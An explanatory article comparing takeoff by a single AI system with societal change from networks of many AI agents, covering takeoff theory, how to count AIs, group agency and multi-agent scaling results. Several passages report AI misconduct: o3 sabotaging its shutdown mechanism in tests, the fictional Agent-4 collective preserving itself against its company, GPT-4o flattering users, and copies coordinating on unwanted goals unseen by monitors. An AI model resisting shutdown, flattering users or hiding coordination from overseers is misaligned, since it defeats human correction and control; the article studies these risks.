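# Societal change from networks of many AI systems, compared with takeoff by a single system

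## Two accounts of how advanced AI could change the world

Many writers on the future of AI expect AI systems to match and then surpass humans at most kinds of mental work. They disagree about what happens next. In one account, a single system pulls far ahead of everyone else, largely by improving itself, and what it or its owner does with that lead determines the future. In the other, a great many AI systems spread through companies, armies, governments and media without any one pulling ahead. These systems trade, compete, cooperate and copy one another, and the combined effect of their interactions changes society.

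Both accounts share a few terms. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. The agent runs on a *model*, which is essentially a large file of learned numbers called *weights*. Whoever holds the weights can start many copies at once, and each running copy is an *instance*. A thousand instances of one model can each work on a different task for a different customer, which makes it hard to say how many AIs there are.

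*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. "Human-level" can be taken to mean able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of fields. This standard comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND. An *intelligence explosion* is accelerating growth in AI ability, caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. It is one possible cause of a takeoff.

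The remaining two terms describe outcomes. In a *multipolar scenario*, several AI systems or their owners hold power and none controls the rest. The opposite is a *singleton*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A lone machine or a tyrant could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic or a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. A singleton can also contain many different independent agents with their own goals. Its defining feature is the ability to solve worldwide coordination problems, such as arms races, that rival powers may be unable to solve.

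### The single-system account, from Good to Bostrom

The single-system account goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

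Good's argument is very short and has two gaps. First, it doesn't specify how much better each generation of machines would be or how long it would take to build, so the gains could shrink until the process stalled. Second, it doesn't require a single machine. Good expected multiple ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones, and the same reasoning would apply if a thousand of them did so in rival laboratories.

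Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, spread the idea under the name "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage and argued that once greater-than-human minds drive progress, it will speed up and will include the creation of still greater minds over still shorter periods. He expected a speedup like the one humans brought over evolution. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can imagine the results of a change, while natural selection has to try each one in the world. Vinge described the singularity as the point at which existing models of the world stop working, and he expected it between 2005 and 2030.

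Yet Vinge's essay fits the single-system account only in part. It lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer that is "awake", a large computer network that may "wake up" together with its users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge thought that the Internet, as a joint tool of humans and machines, might reach the singularity first. The essay does not explain how a network would wake up, and the result would still be one entity made up of many. But the idea that the mind that overtakes humanity might consist of many parts has been in this debate for as long as the word "singularity" has.

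Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) worked the single-system account out in far more detail. As Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, summarises it in a reading guide to the book, Bostrom sorts takeoffs by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A simple equation describes what sets the pace:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

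Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. As long as people supply the effort, it grows with budgets and staff. After a point Bostrom calls crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so each gain in intelligence increases the effort that goes into the next one.

The speed of takeoff depends on recalcitrance, the denominator. Suppose that effort is proportional to intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If it falls, growth is faster than exponential. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear and there is no explosion. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall around human level, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. Grace was not persuaded. As one check, she compared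 funding for renewable energy with several measures of progress in it, and found surprisingly little relation between them. A single technology cannot settle the matter, but her finding is a reason not to assume that more effort brings proportionally faster improvement.

*Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) describes Bostrom's argument that the speed of takeoff affects the gap between competitors. Bostrom asks whether one project will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In the historical cases he examined, the leading project was between a few months and a few years ahead of the next. Such a lead matters little in a takeoff that lasts decades, but if takeoff lasts weeks, the leader can finish before the runner-up has started. Bostrom added that people who gained such an advantage might hold back from forming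 a singleton, and that a superintelligent AI was less likely to hold back.

In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a largely admiring review of the book, Brundage (2015) thought the book hardly settled whether one project could do this. The review cites the economist Robin Hanson, who sees "intelligence" as just a name for being good at many mental tasks by having many good mental modules. On this view, there is no single place to improve it, and Hanson saw no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. Hanson had already debated the question at length with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose analysis separates local intelligence explosions from distributed ones.

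### Three perspectives and a kind of risk without a culprit

Critics often complained that the single-system account assumes too much about what advanced AI will look like. In 2020 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, presented this account alongside two alternatives and called it the *superintelligence perspective*. It concerns an AI agent vastly superior to humans in cognitive ability, and is most useful for thinking about a fast takeoff.

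The *ecology perspective* replaces the single agent with a diverse, worldwide population of AI systems. Some resemble agents, while others are more like services or corporations. Alone or with people, they can do strategically important work that humans could not otherwise do. Dafoe's examples include Eric Drexler's forecast that AI will arrive as many narrow services, and Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which machine copies of human minds displace biological people from the economy without superintelligence taking over on any particular day.

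The *general-purpose technology perspective* treats AI as a technology like steam power, electricity or the computer. It doesn't depend on AI systems being agents or being especially powerful. Fairly mundane AI could reduce labour's share of income, make surveillance and repression cheaper, concentrate world markets in fewer firms and undermine nuclear stability. Dafoe judged this the closest of the three perspectives to the views of most economists and policy analysts.

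Dafoe holds that the three perspectives are compatible. Even someone who worries mainly about superintelligence has reason to ask what kind of economy and international order it would emerge in, and the general-purpose technology perspective helps to answer that. This seems right for perspectives, but forecasts can conflict, since at any given moment either one actor can dominate everyone else or none can. Conflicting forecasts can still come true at different times. A world of many systems might last for years and then give way to a singleton, because one competitor pulled far ahead of the rest or because, as Bostrom allowed in 2005, the many came to accept the same basic values.

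Where to look for danger also depends on the perspective. Dafoe observed that most analyses of AI risk deal with misuse or accidents. *Misuse* means that a person uses AI unethically. An *accident* is unintended harm from a system whose developers could, in principle, have foreseen or prevented it. In both cases, someone close to the harm could have averted it with better motives, more caution or more skill. *Structural risk* is harm that arises from interactions among many actors rather than from a single misuse or accident. Dafoe's example is the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change. It is hard to identify an engineer or a driver whose better conduct would have prevented any of these.

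If the danger lies in one superintelligent agent, it makes sense to concentrate on the few groups most likely to build it. But testing each system before release will not catch a structural harm, because every system involved may do exactly what its owner wants. Dafoe therefore thought the ecology and general-purpose technology perspectives call for work across a much wider range of institutions, and saw no reason to suppose that they imply a smaller total risk.

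### What "takeoff" bundles together

Much of the dispute between the two accounts is about takeoff, a word that covers several separate claims. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) distinguishes them. A transition from some level of AI ability to a much higher and riskier one is *fast* if it happens very rapidly, *discontinuous* if it happens much faster than one would have predicted from past trends, and *concentrated* if it leaves one actor or group with much more powerful AI than anyone else has. An *intelligence explosion* requires AI-driven feedback to cause explosive growth, at least for a while. *Recursive self-improvement* is a narrower idea, in which a particular system improves itself, then uses the improved abilities to do so again.

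Any of these can be true without the others. Speed does not require feedback. If the world already has far more computing hardware than a new algorithm needs, AI ability can jump as soon as somebody finds the algorithm. Feedback does not require a system that works on itself, and a system that does may soon run out of improvements to make.

A takeoff can be fast and still involve many actors. Suppose five companies in three countries each have AI agents that can do most of the work of AI research. Their discoveries spread because researchers change employers and publish papers, and the companies study one another's products. In one year AI advances as much as it had in the previous ten, yet the leading company is never more than a month ahead of the last. Feedback drives this takeoff, since AI does the research that improves AI. But no company becomes dominant, and no single system improves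 itself, because each new generation of agents draws on what all five companies have learned. At ten times the old pace, however, a one-month lead represents as much progress as a ten-month lead did before, so the companies stay level only if copying speeds up along with invention.

A spread-out takeoff could still be dangerous. Carlsmith points out that no single human or human institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans. Humans could likewise lose power to many competing AI systems, even if none of them dominated the rest.

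Rapid gains in AI ability need not bring equally rapid social change. Sarma and colleagues treat the two as separate disputes, with deployment, the actual use of AI in the economy, as the step between them. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Both dates now look very late. The 69-year gap between them is more informative, because it suggests that respondents expected a long delay before society lets machines do all the work they are capable of. Some of the gap may come from the questions' wording, since framing can shift answers to such surveys by ten to fifteen years.

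### Agents in large numbers

Groups of AI agents are already in use. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one in which a computer can check every step. Dozens of agents wrote it. By 9 November, a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced such a proof with general tools and a shared database, as Martin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. According to Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on a mathematics problem. Davenport doubts that people can keep track of more than about ten. Outside developers can now assemble teams as well. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, the manual for a tool still in preview, describes named agents that split up a task and coordinate on a shared message board while a verifier checks their work.

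The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2026), in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, concludes that the frontier of AI is now what a colony of models can accomplish together. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that swarms of agents will bring dramatic gains in ability. The mathematical feats do not establish which of the two accounts is right. Anthropic's thousand agents ran on one model and worked on one company's project, so they are evidence that many instances can cooperate, but not that power will be spread among many owners.

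They do make the points of dispute more concrete. Are a thousand instances of one model a thousand systems or one, and does the answer change if a thousand different customers give the instructions? Can a group do things that none of its members could do alone, even with more time, or does it only do the same things sooner? How fast would AI improve if the improvements came from many places at once, and would the leader's advantage grow or shrink? If no single system is in charge, who or what could still change the direction of events?

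## What counts as one AI system and what counts as many

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) asks how many AI actors took part in an imagined case. A household assistant offers to speed up a slow internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and sends several small open-source models to probe the router, while a smart speaker from a third company helps coordinate the work. Three months later, FBI agents come to the door because at some point an AI used a defence contractor's network without permission.

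The number of systems depends on what one counts. The assistant and its copies are one system if one counts *sets of weights*, but eighteen if one counts *running instances*, each with its own task and its own memory of the work so far. Counting *developers or owners* gives several. Counting *distinct goals* treats instances that act together towards the same outcomes as one agent, whatever models they run on, so the whole group might be one agent or a dozen.

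Counting systems by owner can give more than one answer, because one company may train a model, another may run it and a customer may give the instructions. Srinivasan (2026) points out that a single request now often passes through specialised agents from different companies, while lawmakers drafting liability rules still assume one agent.

The four counts rarely differ for people, because a person has one brain, exists in one copy, answers for their own conduct and has a more or less coherent set of aims. Software can be copied along with its memory, so two instances may start out identical and then diverge. If two companies in a lawsuit each hired an instance of the same model, the instances would have the same weights but opposite goals, since each would be working to defeat the other. Training can produce a similar split. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* gives the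 example of a model trained to write code in some contexts and to criticise code in others. If the model can tell the contexts apart, it may be useful to think of its behaviour as that of two agents.

Goals are the hardest of the four to count. Arbel and colleagues illustrate a test with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two. But if each twin is satisfied whenever either gets what she wants, punishing one alone deters neither, and the law should treat them as one. The same test works for AI instances, conscious or not, because it depends only on whether a loss to one changes what another does.

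### Four hard cases

*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), shows how widely counts of AI systems can differ. It imagines a leading company, OpenBrain, running 200,000 copies of one model, Agent-3, in the spring of 2027. By September the company has 300,000 copies of the next model, Agent-4, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a person. They form a "corporation-within-a-corporation" that does a year of work every week. The number of workers is also open to argument. The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of only 50,000 sped-up human coders, because each artificial coder takes roughly four copies to run.

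By that September, OpenBrain's staff say "Agent-4 thinks" and mean the whole collective. Kokotajlo and colleagues defend this usage by arguing that the collective is far more uniform than any human organisation and has few internal factions. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, since that happens constantly during research, but the collective tries to preserve itself and expand. Kokotajlo and colleagues count the copies as one agent because they assume the copies share a goal.

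Experiments on real models give some reason to question that assumption. In tests by Palisade Research that Arbel and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Among the models that already resisted shutdown, resistance rose when researchers added that the computer held the only copy and that the model would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies, but the added wording may simply have made the shutdown sound more dramatic. Either way, individual instances of o3 resisted shutdown, which the copies in *AI 2027* are not supposed to do. The scenario's answer would be that training inside a large collective removes the habit because resisting gets in the way of the work.

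Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has popularised the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He describes a single model that can run as millions of instances on the computers that trained it, with each instance able to act independently on unrelated tasks. This specifies one set of weights and, roughly, the number of instances, but not whether the instances share goals. He says the geniuses could have motives that range from complete obedience to something "strange and alien", which can mean either that nobody knows what their shared motive will be or that motives will vary from one genius to the next. If all 50 million are obedient, they are an instrument of whoever owns the data centre, but if their aims differ, they are closer to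 an actual country. The phrase also doesn't specify the number of owners. One segment of Patel's podcast interview with Amodei is about why China and America can't both have such a country.

In a *fully automated company*, AI systems both do the work and manage it. Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form for this, the A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. The owner gives a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, and an action legally counts as the company's only if it carries that certificate. The manager can give limited permissions to other AIs from any developer, so the company may contain many sets of weights and a number of instances that changes by the hour. Its human owners remain identifiable throughout. Argentina's president has proposed a looser form, the "non-human corporation", in which human shareholders would be optional, according to *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI*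 (Pearson, 2026), so the number of owners could fall to zero.

Arbel and colleagues expect such a company to end up with a coherent set of goals. An AI needs money and computing power for almost anything it might pursue, so a manager that controls these has reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Companies whose managers choose badly will run out of both. The weak point in this argument is that managers have to recognise which AIs share their goals, and the same article observes that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different ends. AI managers could test a candidate in thousands of trial situations, which no human employer can do, but it is unclear how much that would help against a candidate that can tell a test from real work. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, goes further and argues that the parts of an AI system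 have the same interests as the whole, so betrayal never happens. This is true by definition if systems are counted by their goals, but it does not follow for agents that merely share weights or an owner.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a collection of AI services that needs no common goal. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources, and stops once it has delivered the result. Developing new services is itself one of the services, so the collection can eventually do whatever people can do, and do it better, although neither the collection nor any service in it has a long-term aim. No single service has this overall ability, just as no single supplier in the aircraft industry can build an airliner alone.

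Drexler argues that superhuman ability does not require a unified agent. Developers may still build one, since customers may well prefer to hand a whole project to one agent rather than assemble a dozen services themselves. Current AI partly fits his account. Most AI tasks still have a definite end, but one general-purpose model now supplies thousands of different services, so there are fewer sets of weights than we would expect if services were specialised.

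| Case | Sets of weights | Running instances | Developers or owners | Distinct goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 in *AI 2027* | One | 300,000 | One company | One, by assumption, and it isn't the company's |
| Amodei's "country of geniuses" | One | Millions | One per data centre | Left open |
| Fully automated company | One or many | Changes by the hour | One or more humans; possibly none in Argentina's version | One, if the managers choose well |
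| Drexler's services | Many | Many, mostly short-lived | Many | Many bounded tasks and no overall goal |

Calling something a "superintelligence" also leaves open whether it is one system or many. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report largely by researchers at Google DeepMind, allows a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances. Its rough standard is that a superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. The report describes two forms that a society of such systems might take. In one, huge numbers of nearly identical instances share what they learn and cooperate closely, much like Agent-4. In the other, diverse specialists and generalists organise themselves through something like a market, which is closer to Drexler's view.

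### When a network is itself an agent

The difference between those two forms is partly a question about *group agents*, organised groups that can be described as having their own beliefs and goals. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out the conditions in *Group Agency* (2011). An agent needs a representation of how things are, a motivation about how they should be, and the capacity to act on the two together. It also has to meet certain standards of rationality at least most of the time, such as not holding contradictory beliefs. A company can meet these conditions, unlike a crowd at a bus stop.

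A group of AI agents can be inconsistent even when each agent is consistent. Suppose three agents agree to release a software update if and only if the code is correct and the tests are adequate. Agent A thinks both conditions are met and votes to release. Agent B thinks the code is correct but the tests are inadequate, and Agent C thinks the tests are adequate but the code is faulty, so both vote no. By two votes to one, the group accepts each condition but rejects the release, even though its rule requires a release when both conditions are met.

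Each agent is consistent, and the contradiction comes from the voting. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements, for every combination of individual views, if it treats all members alike and all propositions alike. To guarantee consistency, a group has to drop one of these requirements. It might vote only on the two conditions and let the conclusion follow, but then it releases the update against the wishes of two of its three members. This is why List and Pettit think a group can have a view of its own that can't be inferred from its members' views on the same question.

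A network of AI agents would meet these conditions if it kept a shared record of its beliefs and goals, could remove contradictions from that record, could get its members to act on the result, and could survive the replacement of its members. An *orchestrator*, an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines the results, can do much of this. The thousand agents that reproduced the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a shared database and a common aim, so they came fairly close to meeting the conditions while the project lasted. The fact that people gave them the aim doesn't count against them, since founders also write a company's charter. The group around the router is a much worse candidate, because it keeps no shared record and no part of it can settle a disagreement. Drexler's economy of services would not qualify as a whole, though a firm within it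 could.

Distance makes the conditions harder to meet. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, applies two results from the theory of distributed computing. The first is that when the connections between computers can fail, a system cannot both keep all its copies of a record consistent and always answer at once. The second is that the failure of even one process can keep the rest from agreeing within any guaranteed time. Takahashi concedes that engineers can usually get around both problems by waiting. But a group agent that spans the planet must then either decide slowly as one or let its parts act quickly on information that may be out of date.

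### How a million instances can carry the risk of one

Copies of one model can act alike without communicating. The weights determine how likely a model is to give each possible response to an input, so two instances that receive the same input have the same tendencies, including the same blind spots. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, to a version that had learned in training to please its users. This version validated people's doubts and reinforced their negative emotions in separate conversations, with no contact between instances, because they had all received the same change to their weights.

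If 1,000 instances each have a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on a given day, the expected number of mistakes is ten a day, whether or not the instances are alike. If their mistakes are independent, nearly every day has between one and twenty. If all the mistakes have the same cause, no instance fails on 99 days out of 100, on average, and all 1,000 fail together on the remaining day. A society can plan for ten failures a day much more easily than for 1,000 at once, particularly if the instances that should have caught the mistake are copies too.

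Most real cases lie in between. For *N* instances whose mistakes have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the standard formula for the number of independent instances that would spread the risk equally well is

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

If the correlation between instances is 0.1, an illustrative figure, either a thousand or a million instances spread risk about as well as ten independent ones. Once the population is large, adding copies does almost nothing to spread the risk further, and only a lower correlation helps.

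Instances of the same model behave less alike when they receive different instructions, build up different memories and make partly random choices. A reasoning model can even conduct something like a debate with itself inside one instance. Instances behave more alike when an update reaches every copy on the same day or when they all read the same misleading web page. Genewein and colleagues note that identical instances can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights, which would keep them similar even as they gain experience. The number of distinct sets of weights is an imperfect guide to independence, since different developers train their models on much of the same public text, but it is still a far better guide than the number of instances. One advantage of using copies is that a developer who finds a flaw can repair all of them at once.

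Copies of an AI system can also coordinate without communicating, because they are similar. If two copies have to pick the same meeting place and can't talk, each can pick the place that seems most obvious to it, and the other is likely to pick the same one. Two copies that share an unwanted goal might coordinate this way, and a person reading their messages would find no sign of it.

### Two ways to sort the possible outcomes

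Takahashi distinguishes four scenarios. In the *singleton* scenario, one AI improves itself until it can counter any move by its opponents. In the *multipolar* scenario, this remains technically possible, but treaties, politics or the interactions between agents prevent it. In the *ecosystem* scenario, improvement runs into limits before any agent gets that far, and the result is a network of interdependent agents that people can't switch off, any more than they can switch off the Internet or the power grid. In the *upper-bound* scenario, AI stays below human level and never learns to operate without human instructions. Agents that write complete formal proofs have made this scenario look much less likely, though people still choose most of the agents' tasks.

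The number of systems plays almost no part in Takahashi's scheme. He regards the multipolar scenario as a kind of ecosystem made up of superintelligences, and the multipolar and ecosystem scenarios differ only in whether one superintelligence might still gain a decisive advantage. He counts agents that could act against one another, so his count depends on how many distinct goals there are. He considers owners only in the multipolar scenario, where the balance may also depend on the people and organisations that develop the AI.

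The AI researcher Beren Millidge, writing in January 2026, sorts outcomes by how widely power is spread. Power is most concentrated in a singleton. In an *oligopoly*, a small number of distinct AIs compete in a fairly stable balance. A *fully diluted* world has an almost unlimited number of AIs, either in an organised market economy or in a harsher struggle for resources. Millidge treats the last two as regions on a sliding scale and distinguishes them by how they can be analysed. Game theory, which follows each player's choices, suits an oligopoly, while a diluted world requires the tools that economists and biologists use for large populations.

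The two schemes can classify the same world differently. Under Millidge's scheme, a world with three rival superintelligences is an oligopoly. Under Takahashi's, it is multipolar if one of them could still win and an ecosystem if none could.

Millidge's scale also relies on distinct goals and the power to pursue them, but at the diluted end it comes close to counting instances. One way to reach that world is for AIs to copy themselves until they use up the available energy, after which the copies compete and natural selection begins. This requires the copies to have separate interests, or at least to differ in how readily they multiply. If a trillion copies kept their original shared goal and acted on it together, and nobody else could resist them, they would form a singleton.

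## When a group of AI systems can do more than its members

The many-system account depends on groups of agents being able to do things that no member could do alone, even with more time. Otherwise a network could be faster than the best system in it, but not more capable.

### The patchwork hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that general ability may first appear in a network of narrower agents, none of which has it alone. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task that humans can routinely perform, and calls the networked form *patchwork AGI*. Most safety research assumes instead that one developer will build AGI as a single agent and can test it before release.

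Their argument begins with AI models' uneven skills. When they wrote, a model could reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Most models also failed at software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. Agents have different strengths and weaknesses because developers give them different tools and *scaffolding*, the software that controls the steps an agent takes. Scaffolding that suits one field often makes an agent worse at others, so agents tend to specialise.

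The next premise is that specialists are cheaper. Frontier models, the most capable available, cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. This supports demand for many specialised agents. Finally, these agents need ways to find and instruct one another, which shared protocols such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent increasingly provide.

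Suppose someone wants a financial report. An orchestrator asks one agent to search for news and company filings, a second to extract the figures from them, and a third to write code that analyses the trends. It then combines the results. If none of the four agents could have produced the report alone, the ability belongs to the group. Tomašev and colleagues think that enough combinations of this kind could add up to general intelligence. This could happen gradually, or quite suddenly if, for instance, somebody introduced an orchestrator that was much better at matching tasks to agents. The group might not need an orchestrator, since agents could buy skills from one another. People could be part of the network too, as long as the agents set the goals and hired humans only for narrow or physical jobs.

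A network has no release date, so it may be hard to tell when it has become an AGI. Tomašev and colleagues propose testing whether the network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of mental work to count as general. They would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities. They would also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

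The test doesn't specify how much time or computing a lone agent gets. An agent with an hour may fail at a task that it would finish in a week. A fair test would give the lone agent as much computing as the whole group uses, or at least enough time that more would make no difference.

### How patchy single models are in late 2026

The three-hour figure is out of date. Genewein and colleagues list some of what frontier AI has done in 2026, including converting a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. But AI abilities are still uneven, and they report fairly broad agreement that current methods are not enough for human-level AGI. The missing abilities include learning after training and making robust decisions in interactive environments.

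These gaps are a problem for the patchwork hypothesis because most models share them, and agents can make up for each other's gaps only if those gaps differ. If no agent can keep learning from experience, connecting a million of them doesn't obviously produce a system that can, although a shared record of discoveries may partly substitute for that learning.

Specialisation also matters less today than the hypothesis suggests. Genewein and colleagues observe that the specialists in current groups are often one general model given different instructions, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. They consider it an open question how far a group of identical models can become more intelligent than its members.

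The premise about cost has held up better, but it may also weaken. According to the cited estimates, the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen at least fivefold a year since 2023. Once a frontier model can do a job for a few cents, finding and connecting a specialist may cost more than it saves.

### Was intelligence always social?

Another argument for networks comes from history. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea of a single mind that raises itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". In their view, each earlier leap in intelligence produced a new way of thinking as a group, not a better individual brain. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of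 their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand his role in the wider economy, yet the accounting system was more intelligent than he was.

Language models learn from the written record of all this cooperation, so Evans and colleagues see AI as the next step in the same sequence. They expect an intelligence explosion, if one comes, to grow out of eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents. They also want institutions to keep such a society in order, instead of relying only on the training of each model.

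Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, so at least one leap in human ability involved better individual brains, even if social life made a larger brain worth having. Later leaps had to be social because nobody could enlarge or copy a brain. AI developers can build larger models and copy them, so the path humans took may not be the quickest for AI.

Evans and colleagues also cite an experiment on what happens inside a single model. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compares two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with their conventional counterparts on 8,262 problems. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer. Another AI model checked the working for signs of conversation, such as asking and answering questions, switching perspective, or reconciling opposed views. DeepSeek-R1 asked and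 answered its own questions about 35 percentage points more often than its counterpart, even after the researchers adjusted for the length of the working. They call this conversation-like pattern a *society of thought*.

To test whether the conversation improves the reasoning, the researchers amplified an internal feature of a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The feature is active when a speaker expresses surprise, as in "Oh!". Accuracy on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing the feature instead lowered accuracy to 23.8%. In a separate experiment, small models rewarded only for correct, properly formatted answers still began to question themselves. Models that had first learned from dialogues improved faster than those that had learned from monologues.

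The puzzle result is striking, but it concerns one feature in one small model, tested on one kind of puzzle. Kim, Lai and colleagues give good reason to think that effective reasoning resembles a conversation, but the whole debate they describe takes place inside a single model. If one model can hold that conversation by itself, it has less need of other agents, so the finding is little evidence that a network will overtake the best single system.

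Groups can also make their members stupider. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, Petter Holme, a network scientist who admires Evans's work, replies that human societies show collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and he cites the diminishing returns of academic science. He suggests that the two forces may now balance, in which case AI agents that learned from human knowledge would soon reach the same limit as humans, though he doesn't claim to know whether this is true. He would prefer people to stop arguing from analogies with human society, since commercial pressure may soon make groups of agents quite unlike it. Agents have already solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so the limit doesn't hold in every field. His warning about analogies still seems right, and experiments on actual groups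 of agents are a better guide.

### The arithmetic of adding agents

A simple calculation helps explain the experimental results. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the agents always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single agent.

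A reliable way to check answers helps much more than voting. If a computer can check whether an answer is correct, the group needs only one member to find the correct one. If their errors are independent, at least one of the three members succeeds 99.2% of the time.

Errors accumulate over long tasks. If a job has ten successive steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). This holds whether one agent does all the steps or ten agents each do one, but each handover adds another chance of error. If a checker catches 80% of the errors and the agent gets one more try at each failed step, the success rate for the whole job rises to about 89%.

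There is also a limit to how much time a group can save. If a share *p* of a task can run in parallel on *n* agents and the rest has to happen in sequence, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

Adding agents speeds up only the part of a task that can be split among agents working in parallel, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If that part is 90% of the task, ten agents finish 5.3 times faster than one, and 100 agents finish 9.2 times faster. No number of agents can finish more than ten times faster, because the remaining 10% takes as long as before.

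Real groups do worse than the formula predicts, because it assumes that the work divides evenly and that coordination adds no work. *SquidAgent* (2026) proposes working in parallel only when the saving exceeds the overhead, which includes waiting for the slowest agent, repeating each other's exploration, and reconciling the results.

### Small groups with the same budget as one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups of up to four. It tested 260 configurations, which combined nine models, six sets of tasks and five ways of organising the work. Some groups worked independently and pooled their output. Others reported to an orchestrator, discussed the task as equals, or did both. Every configuration had the same tools and the same total computing budget, which the members of a group had to share.

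| Tasks | Lone agent's success rate | Best group compared with lone agent | Worst group compared with lone agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (orchestrator) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (equals) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (equals) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (orchestrator) |
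| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (orchestrator and discussion) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −39.1% (orchestrator and discussion) | −70.0% (independent) |

The percentages in the last two columns are relative changes. In financial analysis, for example, an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. This work is easy to divide among agents, because one can read company filings while another follows the news. The steps of the planning tasks must be done in order. To craft an object, a lone agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and makes the object. In a group, the orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes a single step to look up, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Messages between the agents used up computing that they needed for the task itself.

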